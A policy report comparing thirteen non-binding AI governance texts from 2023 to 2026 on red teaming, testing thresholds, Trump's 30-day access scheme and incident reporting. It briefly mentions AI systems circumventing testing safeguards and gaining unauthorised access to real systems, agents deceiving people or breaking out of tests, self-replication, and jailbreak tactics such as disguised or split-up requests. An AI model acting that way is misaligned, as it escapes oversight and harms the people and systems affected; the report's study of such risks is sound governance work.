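# Non-binding international AI instruments: what they say on security, red teaming and provenance, and how they fit together

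## What a non-binding AI instrument is, and the texts compared here

A non-binding international AI instrument is a written promise or recommendation about artificial intelligence that governments, international bodies or companies adopt without making it enforceable between themselves. UN resolutions, summit declarations, codes of conduct and company pledges are examples. A government that ignores one does not breach a treaty and cannot be taken to court for it. States and AI companies have produced many such texts since 2023, and the table below lists thirteen, dated from July 2023 to 4 December 2026. Two of the thirteen are orders of US presidents, which do bind some people and are therefore a useful test of what "non-binding" means.

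Five practical matters recur in the texts: testing models by attacking them, sharing information about dangers and accidents, guarding models against theft, marking AI-generated content, and handling personal data. A reader needs four technical terms to follow the texts. Three of these terms have working definitions in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

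Model weights are the learned numbers inside a trained model that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who copies them can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight models.

Red teaming is a structured attempt to find a system's flaws by behaving as an adversary would. Biden's definition is broad, covering discriminatory answers, unforeseen behaviour and deliberate misuse. Testing whether a system produces slurs and testing whether it provides nerve-agent recipes therefore both count as red teaming.

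Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how someone made or changed it. A watermark is one way to carry that information. It is a signal built into the image, sound, video or text itself that a detector can find later and that is typically hard to remove.

### Soft law, and why states choose it

Lawyers call non-binding commitments soft law. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, define it as norms, codes, principles, standards or guidelines that "lack the enforceable character of hard law". They use the term broadly enough to include an insurer's conditions for coverage or a laboratory's house procedures. For comparing international texts, it is more useful to limit the term to written commitments or recommendations that states or companies adopt without making them legally enforceable between themselves.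 A government may still enforce the same content at home.

The main attraction of a non-binding instrument is speed. A summit declaration is finished on the day the leaders endorse it. A treaty binds a state only after negotiators settle the text, governments sign it and that state ratifies it, often through a vote in parliament. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, has to go through this process.

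Non-binding mechanisms also have no built-in penalty for non-compliance, according to *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a paper from K4DD, a British research programme on development and diplomacy. This draws in more participants and makes the texts easier to revise as the technology changes. It also lets businesses and civil society groups take part alongside states. Companies cannot join a treaty, but nine companies and nine governments signed the Paris Call of November 2026.

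But a promise that can be broken without penalty attracts signatures partly for that reason, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that anyone will behave differently. K4DD ranks the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, among the most inclusive and "theoretically effective" texts it surveyed, because it applies to all 194 member states. But near-universal adoption shows little more than that hardly any government objected to the wording.

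Soft law has no sanctions and no tribunal. The lack of a tribunal is at least as much a problem for interpretation as for punishment. When a signatory promises to do something "where appropriate", no judge will rule on what was appropriate, so each signatory reads the phrase as it likes.

Wallach and colleagues reply that soft law can still bring non-legal enforcement, shape how states behave, and let states try out commitments before formalising them. Their example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948 without binding force. It is a good example, though the two treaties that turned most of its content into law did not come into force until 1976. They would prefer a treaty on AI, but they argue that international governance cannot wait for one and that most of it does not need one. Of the five components in the governance framework they build on, only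 one, a body with limited enforcement powers, would require a treaty.

### Resolutions, declarations and executive orders

Three legal forms are easy to confuse, since all of them come out under official letterheads and in similar prose.

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can bind members on internal matters such as the organisation's budget, but it can only make recommendations on a subject like AI. The Security Council can bind states, but none of the thirteen texts comes from it. Wallach and colleagues still credit Assembly resolutions with "significant normative weight", because they show what the world's governments were willing to endorse together. Resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, has this form, as does the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital policy that the Assembly adopted that September as an annex to a resolution.

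A summit declaration records political intent, and its drafters word it so that it won't be mistaken for a treaty. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, for example, is barely two pages long and contains the word "voluntary" ten times. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it held no concrete commitments. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed it, and it is hard to imagine them all endorsing a text that imposed real duties.

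Governments also have to act through domestic law to carry out what they intend. Ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 under Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. They agreed to treat protecting those chains as a "shared endeavour", in the words of Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). In March, the State Department had announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet, searched the spending records for *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) but could not establish how much of that money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but acknowledges that critics have faulted it as a whole for being non-binding.

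Unlike a non-binding instrument, an executive order is a US president's instruction that federal agencies must obey until a president withdraws it. It has no force abroad, and it applies to private companies only where an existing statute gives the president power over them.

Company pledges and codes of conduct fit none of these forms. In a pledge, such as the Seoul Commitments of 2024, companies make promises about their own conduct. By contrast, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote the Hiroshima Code of 2023 for AI developers, who decide whether to follow it.

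### How far "non-binding" can mislead

In a table of AI governance texts, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) labels each one "voluntary" or "binding". It lists Resolution 78/265, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Bletchley Declaration as voluntary, and Order 14110 as binding. The labels are fair as a first approximation, but they don't work for individual clauses, and the two executive orders show why.

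In section 4.2 of Order 14110, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showing an intent to develop, very powerful models. The reports were mandatory under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. Companies had to report on their training plans, on who held the model weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

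But earlier in the order, in section 4.1, Biden ordered the standards agency NIST to write guidelines for red teaming within 270 days, with the aim of "promoting consensus industry standards". Nothing in that section required companies to follow them. The same order therefore contained binding duties for officials and a few companies, and voluntary guidance for the rest of the industry.

Biden's executive order placed no obligations on developers abroad, but it could have led the US government to collect information about them. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train certain large models, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

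By contrast, Trump's own Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instructs several agencies to design, within 60 days, a "voluntary framework" through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order binds the agencies but not the developers, and Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

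The disclaimer covers only "this section", meaning section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws already give agencies. Trump declined to create a licensing power with this order, but he kept any power that a president already had under other statutes.

### The thirteen texts

| Date | Text | Issuer | Addressee | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House company commitments | Seven AI companies, at the White House's invitation | The same companies | Company pledge |
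| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | US agencies and, through them, some companies | Executive order |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima Code | G7 leaders | Organisations developing advanced AI | Code of conduct |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | States at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain | Mainly the same states | Summit declaration |
| 21 March 2024 | UN resolution 78/265 | UN General Assembly | Mainly UN member states | General Assembly resolution |
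| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Commitments | AI companies, with the British and South Korean governments as hosts | The same companies | Company pledge |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly | UN member states, with some calls on companies | Annex to a General Assembly resolution |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | States and two international organisations | The same parties | Summit declaration |
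| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | President Trump | US agencies; developers by invitation | Executive order |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | National leaders and ministers, and the European Commission's president | Companies, governments, UN member states | Leaders' joint statement |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Nine states and nine companies | Policy makers, researchers, developers | Joint declaration of states and companies |
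| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Ten states | The same states | Intergovernmental declaration |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation, a British charity | Anyone making choices about AI | Statement of principles |

The Paris Call also circulates under another name because the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dumfries House Principles are the softest of the thirteen texts. They grew out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles convened in Scotland in September 2026. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as drawn up with Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and others. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names contributors and the companies they came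 from, but no signatories, and disclaims any aim to "prescribe a regulatory system".

### Five questions to put to any clause

Readers can learn what anyone has promised from an instrument's clauses, but they can learn little from labels such as "declaration" or "commitment". Five questions cover most of the clauses' content.

1. **Who must act?** Find the grammatical subject, then look at the signatures. In the Paris Call, "policy makers, researchers and developers" commit to a common framework for evaluating models, but only governments and companies signed, so nobody has promised anything on the researchers' behalf. The Call for Control, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has a wider gap. Its signatories call on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and not one company signed. The word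 "mandatory" there describes what the leaders would like.

2. **How strong is the verb?** From strong to weak, a rough ladder runs: "shall", "commit to", "agree to", "call for" or "should", "recognise", "take note of". Drafters move up and down it within a page. Under the Paris Call developers "commit" to build in ways of shutting a model down, but only "acknowledge" the risk that someone strips the safeguards out of a model. On incident reporting the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which is about as little as one can promise in English.

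3. **What triggers the duty?** It might be a quantity of computing power, an accident, a planned release or an official's decision. If the text has no trigger, the signatory decides when the duty begins. Phrases like "where appropriate" have much the same effect.

4. **By when?** A promise with no date is hard to break, because the signatory can always be about to keep it.

5. **Who checks?** The answer could be a regulator, an outside evaluator, the other signatories or the public. Often it is nobody.

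In the New Delhi Declaration, the signatories "take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI", a scheme to widen access to computing power and other AI resources, as a "voluntary and non-binding framework". The clause covers everyone who endorsed the text, but its verb is the weakest available. The UN General Assembly put on record in 2001 that "takes note of" is neutral and expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and diplomats use the same vocabulary at summits. The clause has no trigger or deadline, and it leaves nothing to check or violate, because the signatories had already fulfilled it by the time they endorsed the declaration. The drafters used the phrase six times, for six different initiatives.

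The Paris Call has a much more substantial clause, in which developers of frontier models "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". "Commit" is about as strong a verb as soft law allows, and the clause is specific enough that an outsider could notice if a company broke it, for example by keeping quiet about a serious risk it knew of.

The answers to the other four questions are less clear. The text does not define "developers of frontier models", and the nine company signatories include Hugging Face, best known for hosting other people's models, and Synthesia, which makes AI video. It is unclear whether either of them owes this disclosure. The clause has no trigger or deadline, so a company might disclose before release, after release, or when a model first shows a dangerous ability inside the lab. It also does not identify a recipient, and telling a government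 in confidence is very different from telling the public. On checking, the same sentence has developers supporting independent evaluation, but "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to carry on as before. Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories accept oversight by "competent national authorities", but that helps only in countries where such an authority exists and has set standards.

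All five questions can be answered for the reporting duty in Order 14110. The actors were companies building models above 10²⁶ operations, and that computing threshold was the trigger. The verb was "shall require", with the Secretary of Commerce as its subject. The Secretary had 90 days to impose the duty, and companies then had to report to the Commerce Department on an ongoing basis.

A text can be precise without being binding, as the access scheme in Order 14409 shows. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The scheme sets a limit of 30 days and names the federal government as the recipient. Developers "would be able to" take part but have no obligation to do so. The Paris clause does commit its signatories, but to something they can largely define for themselves.

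## Red teaming and testing before release

At least nine of the thirteen texts have clauses on testing AI models, but these clauses rarely cover the same step. Testing before release has six steps. The developer decides what to test, testers get access to the model, they attack it or run it through a benchmark, they compare the result with a threshold, they report what they found, and the developer decides whether to release the model. A company can keep a promise about one of these steps and still handle the other five however it chooses.

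One example can illustrate all six. Suppose an American company has just trained a language model, Kestrel, and wants to know whether the model would help an unskilled person break into a hospital's computer network.

### Choosing the dangers and admitting the testers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so the company has to choose whether to test Kestrel with those refusals in place or removed. Testing with them shows what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while testing without them shows what someone could get by stealing the weights or finding a way around the refusals. Under the definition in Biden's Order 14110, as published in the Federal Register, safeguards made no difference to whether a model counted as dangerous. In the Seoul Commitments, companies agreed to consider both a model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work, according to the full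 text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The company also has to choose which dangers to look for. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), seven companies promised to give significant attention to five: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the effects of connecting a model to tools and physical systems; models that copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias. Three months later the G7 leaders adopted much of that list, some of it word for word, in action 1 of the Hiroshima Code (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*). They added nuclear weapons, models that train other models, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

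In Seoul, companies promised red teaming only for "severe and novel threats". Their White House promise also covers bias, so a company that tested a model for hacking and weapons risks but never for bias would break that promise while still keeping the Seoul one.

The testers then need access to Kestrel. Outsiders might get three days with a chat window, or two months with a version that never refuses and with logs of the model's reasoning. If the testers with the chat window find nothing, Kestrel may be harmless, or they may not have been able to test it thoroughly enough to find a problem.

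The companies that made the White House and Seoul commitments promised both internal and external red teaming, and the G7 asked for independent external testing, but none of them said how much access external testers should get. The Call for Control comes closer to specifying this. The text from the President of the Republic of Finland calls for qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". But the companies would have to give that access, and none of them signed the Call. The Seoul companies also promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all", which seems inconsistent with their promise of external red teaming earlier in the same document.

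Governments can also act as external testers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome of a Bletchley summit session attended by ten states, the EU and a group of AI companies. The governments recognised that they have an increasing role in ensuring that frontier models are externally evaluated before and after deployment. They also planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where a model would be used. The companies acknowledged a responsibility to test but did not promise to hand anything over. China joined the main Bletchley Declaration but did not take part in this session.

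Testing AI systems that are good at hacking carries its own risks. In 2023, the G7 asked developers to test in secure environments. By September 2026, the Call for Control was warning that AI systems had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

### Attacks, scores and thresholds

Testers who have access to a model can red team it or run benchmarks. Red teamers improvise. They try disguised requests, break a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, or give the model tools and watch what it does with them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way each time. If Kestrel breaks into 42 of 60 simulated networks, it scores 70%, and the company can compare that with the score of last year's model. Red teamers can find flaws that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but their results are harder to compare because they also depend on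 the team's skill.

Biden defined red teaming as a "structured testing effort", often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, but did not specify how many testers are enough, how long they need or what they should count as a finding. He left those questions to NIST's guidelines. He also told the Energy Department to plan tools to check whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats.

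*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is much vaguer. It puts "appropriate evaluation metrics" and "tools for safety testing" on an agenda for national policies, and affirms that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. It does not use the term "red teaming".

It does not occur either in the passage on testing in UN resolution 78/265, which has the widest backing and the least detail. The draft that the UN General Assembly adopted, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), encourages member states, "where appropriate", to promote trustworthy AI by encouraging effective measures for testing systems before deployment. It calls for these measures to be "internationally interoperable", meaning that one country's tests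 should work with another's. It also calls for testing standards that help to protect people from discrimination and misuse, and for the protection of personal data during tests, which the other clauses on testing do not mention. The resolution covers only non-military systems, as AGORA's copy of the adopted text confirms.

A score of 70% means little until someone has decided what score is too high. The Seoul companies agreed to set their own thresholds. Each company describes the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explains how it chose that point, and gives examples. Governments may contribute "as appropriate". The companies also accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which rules out the vaguest thresholds. But a company that wants to release Kestrel can still set its hacking threshold at 80%.

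At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In September 2026, the Call for Control's signatories were still only asking UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", and they did not name a threshold.

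### Reports, and the decision to release

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report tests of their models but did not require them to run any. Until NIST had written its guidance, a company with a large enough model had to report the results of any red teaming it had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

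The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. The G7 asked for much the same in action 3 of the Hiroshima Code. Under the Seoul commitments, companies could also withhold sensitive commercial information. They promised to share what they could not publish with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

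The Seoul Commitments have the strongest clause on release. If a company cannot bring the risk below its own threshold, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which ties the release decision to test results. The clause is weakened because the company sets the threshold itself and may revise it as long as it explains the change publicly.

In the Call for Control, the leaders used tougher wording, calling for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but they did not ask companies to hold back a model that fails. Under the Call, the company could test Kestrel, publish an alarming result and release the model the same day.

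### The 30-day access scheme

Trump's Order 14409 covers access in more detail than any of the other texts, but for one danger only. The classified benchmark used to decide which models are "covered frontier models" measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

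A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can start the 30-day period of government access, under agreed rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government also choose together which "trusted partners" get the model next, so that defenders, such as operators of power grids or banks, can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool.

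Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security, an online law journal, reports that a draft from May allowed 90 days. Trump pulled that draft hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The version he signed in June shortened the period and added a clause that disclaims any licensing requirement.

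Government access to models predates the new scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes earlier agreements that let NIST test major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not cover other developers or let the public see the results. The briefing also lists ways the new scheme could fall short. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. A government store of sensitive details about models would also attract attackers.

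Nobody outside the process can check how the agencies handled these problems, because the administration has kept the finished framework secret. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. The government's list of withheld records does show that the framework exists. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the list includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026, one day before the order's deadline.

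The secrecy has consequences abroad. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it is unclear whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company might have to choose between this scheme and testing by Britain's AI institute. The scheme also gives Chinese developers little reason to take part. A source told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Axios also reported that the framework does not restrict open models after release. Nobody can recall published weights, so a test can keep an open-weight model's weights out of circulation only if it takes place before release.

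The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors while the government keeps the final decision, and that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The research centres have the advantage of not depending on AI developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

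*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, also argues that the scheme is not voluntary in practice. On 26 June, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners, which it said was at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. These events happened before the framework was finished, so they are better evidence of how officials and one company behaved under pressure than of how the written scheme works.

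### When compute and capability disagree

Order 14110 had a compute threshold, based on the amount of calculation, while Order 14409 has a capability threshold, based on what a model can do. The two can be far apart, as in the case of Kestrel.

Kestrel has 300 billion weights, which engineers also call parameters. The company trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter per token:

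6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is roughly a quarter of Biden's 10²⁶ threshold. Kestrel is slightly behind the best models of its day in general ability, but it is excellent at hacking, where it scores 70%. Suppose the NSA's secret threshold on a similar test is 50%, and that the company has signed or endorsed every text open to companies.

| Text | What brings a model into scope | Result for Kestrel |
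|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (before its revocation) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | No report due |
| White House commitments | Overall more powerful than the industry frontier | In scope if the frontier means that of July 2023, out of scope if it moves |
| Hiroshima Code | "Most advanced AI systems", with no number | The company decides |
| Seoul Commitments | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | The company can argue that Kestrel falls short |
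| Order 14409 | The NSA's classified cyber threshold | Covered, but the company need not offer access |
| Call for Control | "Frontier AI models", with no definition | The company has promised nothing |
| Paris Call (also called the Paris Declaration) | "Frontier models", with no definition | The company decides |

Kestrel is clearly in scope only under Order 14409, where taking part is optional. The White House and Seoul texts don't clearly cover it because they compare models by overall ability, and a model can be second-rate overall but still the best at breaking into computer systems. The Bletchley Declaration includes narrow AI systems with harmful capabilities in its description of the frontier, but attaches no specific duty to that description.

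A model's abilities, which benchmarks measure, depend on more than the compute used to train it. Better training methods produce more ability from the same amount of compute. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and users can add ability after training by giving the model tools or letting it try many times. Conversely, a company might use 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that makes superb video but cannot hack anything. That model would exceed Biden's compute threshold, but the NSA would have no interest in it.

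Biden's order contained both a capability test and a compute test. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether the model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk, such as powerful hacking. Kestrel fits that definition, but the company would have had no report to file, because the duty to report depended on compute alone until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions. The order set a much lower compute threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which suggests that the drafters knew a single number works poorly across fields.

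Compute still has advantages as a trigger. A company can calculate it before training starts, and the result doesn't depend on the skill of testers. Officials can also anticipate large training runs. Biden required owners of computing clusters to report any with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, and such a cluster, at full capacity, would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. Capability, by contrast, can't be scored until there is a model to test. The score will be too low if the testers are unskilled or rushed, and a developer that wants to avoid a designation has little reason to help them do better.

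Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government could keep its red-teaming benchmarks classified but publish an evolving compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they are under review. That would be better than keeping the screen secret too. Kestrel suggests that the screen should not rely on compute alone, or that it would have to be set well below 10²⁶.

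### Red teaming without a shared method

A more basic objection to nearly all these clauses is that governments and companies promise "red teaming" without agreeing on what a red team has to do. An afternoon's work by a contractor and a three-month campaign can therefore both satisfy the same clause. Benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 30%, while one that allows five and counts any success will report 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Both figures are correct, but under a 50% limit the model would pass at the first laboratory and fail at the second.

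The companies conceded much of this at the start, when they described red teaming in the White House commitments as "an open area of scientific inquiry". *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), which followed a workshop in October 2023, went further and concluded that research did not yet provide the technical means to support what regulators were asking for. Testers have learned a good deal since then, but their improved tests are not necessarily comparable with one another.

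National AI institutes have run joint exercises to find out how much differences in testing method matter. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the International Network's first exercise. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts when answering from a given document, and on its ability in several languages. They found that even small differences in method could affect the results. Singapore's institute then led an exercise on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the institutes concluded that people still had to check an AI judge's grades. A third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. The developers had already released the three models in the first two exercises,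 so those exercises did not test whether a company would give several governments access to an unreleased model.

For three years, governments have answered this objection by saying that common protocols are on their way. The answer has some merit, but progress has been slow. At Bletchley in 2023 they planned to work towards shared testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards. In Seoul in 2024 ministers agreed to collaborate on testing guidelines. In November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the Paris Declaration, committed to establishing a common framework for evaluation, supported by common technical standards. This commitment suggests that the earlier efforts had not produced such a framework.

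The Paris signatories added a commitment to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. They did not say who decides which findings are sensitive. Findings on weapons and hacking are the most likely to be withheld, so the repository may mostly cover risks that worry governments less.

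A standard format is also easier to agree on than a standard method. Two laboratories using the same format but different methods could report 30% and 83% for the same model. The format would prevent confusion only if it required them to state the number of attempts, the tools the model had, and whether its refusals were switched on.

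## Sharing information and reporting incidents

Most of the thirteen texts ask for some kind of information sharing. The phrase covers four separate flows: from companies to governments, between companies, between governments, and from anyone to the public. The Paris Call, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text, names the first three in a single sentence. One flow does not guarantee another. For example, a company can warn its rivals about a flaw without telling any government, and a government that learns of an accident in confidence may be unable to tell the people it affected.

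The information also differs in kind. A test result describes what a model can do under test conditions. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, in a model's safeguards or in ordinary software that a model has searched for bugs. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm, nearly did so, or acted outside its permitted bounds. Warning signs come before an incident, for example when a model still in development first completes part of a dangerous task. An unpatched vulnerability should usually stay secret until there is a fix, but the victim of an incident needs to know immediately.

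### From companies to governments

Biden's Order 14110 left the timing of company reports to the Commerce Department, which proposed a quarterly schedule. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) notes that the proposed rule also let officials ask companies follow-up questions that went beyond red teaming. A quarterly schedule suits training plans and test results but is too slow for accidents, since a company that had one the day after filing could wait three months to report it. In any case, Biden did not require AI developers to report accidents. The closest he came was in health care, where he ordered a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI.

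In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Action 4 of the Hiroshima Code adds evaluation reports and incidents to that list, and names industry, governments, civil society and academia as recipients. It also asks developers to share the information with public authorities "as appropriate" and to protect intellectual property when they do.

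Under the Seoul Commitments, companies promise to tell "trusted actors" more than they tell the public, but only about how they carry out their other commitments, such as assessing risks and setting thresholds. A company could keep this promise without telling its home government about an accident.

Pistillo and Stix found that none of the voluntary texts they reviewed required companies to share information about dangerous capabilities before deployment. They propose dividing each dangerous capability into zones. For hacking, an early zone might be finding known bugs in a small program, and a late one might be breaking into a well-defended network unaided. A developer would tell a national AI institute as soon as its own tests showed that a model had entered a new zone. The institute would guard the information more closely as models approached the limit, classifying it if necessary. It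 would also exchange the information with foreign institutes that could keep it equally secure.

The scheme depends on developers agreeing on the steps towards each danger, and a new model might skip several steps at once. But a deadline for reporting warning signs is feasible. The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the test for "high impact capabilities", or of learning that it will.

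### The cybersecurity clearinghouse

According to the text on the White House website, Trump's Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws so that teams don't interfere with each other, check that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and get patches distributed. For example, if a model found a flaw in the software that controls a hospital's infusion pumps, the clearinghouse could confirm the flaw, work with the manufacturer on a patch, and help hospitals install the patch before attackers learned of the flaw.

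The clearinghouse deals with flaws in software, many of which AI will find. Because the order puts "AI" in its name, it is easy to mistake for a place to report AI incidents, such as an agent deceiving a stranger or breaking out of a test.

The clearinghouse's secrecy rules are also unclear. Trump listed protections covering confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property for the government's early access to models, but the clearinghouse clause has no such list. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, expect the clearinghouse to shape what AI security tools can disclose, to whom and when. Those decisions matter because attackers could use a central store of unpatched flaws to find targets.

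### Between companies

The White House companies also promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for sharing standards and information. Five days later, four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One of its aims was to set up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI risks.

The Forum did not announce an information-sharing agreement until March 2025. All its members had signed, including Amazon and Meta, which had joined in the meantime. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. Members share this information among themselves, so a developer outside the Forum hears of a problem only if someone chooses to pass it on. The agreement probably does more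 than any government text to help laboratories warn each other, but outsiders have little way of knowing how often members use it.

### Between governments

At Bletchley, some governments planned to share test results. In the September 2026 Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders asked governments and regional organisations for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They did not define "serious", and "shared" could mean a common form, a joint database or just a habit of informing one another.

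The Paris signatories called rapid alert systems "essential" to stop harm from cascading, and wanted to build them on existing arrangements for responding to incidents, including cyber incidents. That is sensible, because national cybersecurity teams already exchange urgent warnings across borders. But no signatory agreed to build or run an alert system.

They also saw value in aligning how they classify incidents and in sharing "timely information" about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "material precursor signals of serious harm". Including precursor signals makes the scope for sharing unusually broad, since it covers warning signs that appear before anyone has been hurt.

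### The public and whistleblowers

Companies that promise to publish what a model can do rarely say when they will. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published its system card, a report on the model's risks and tests, 87 days later, on 8 August.

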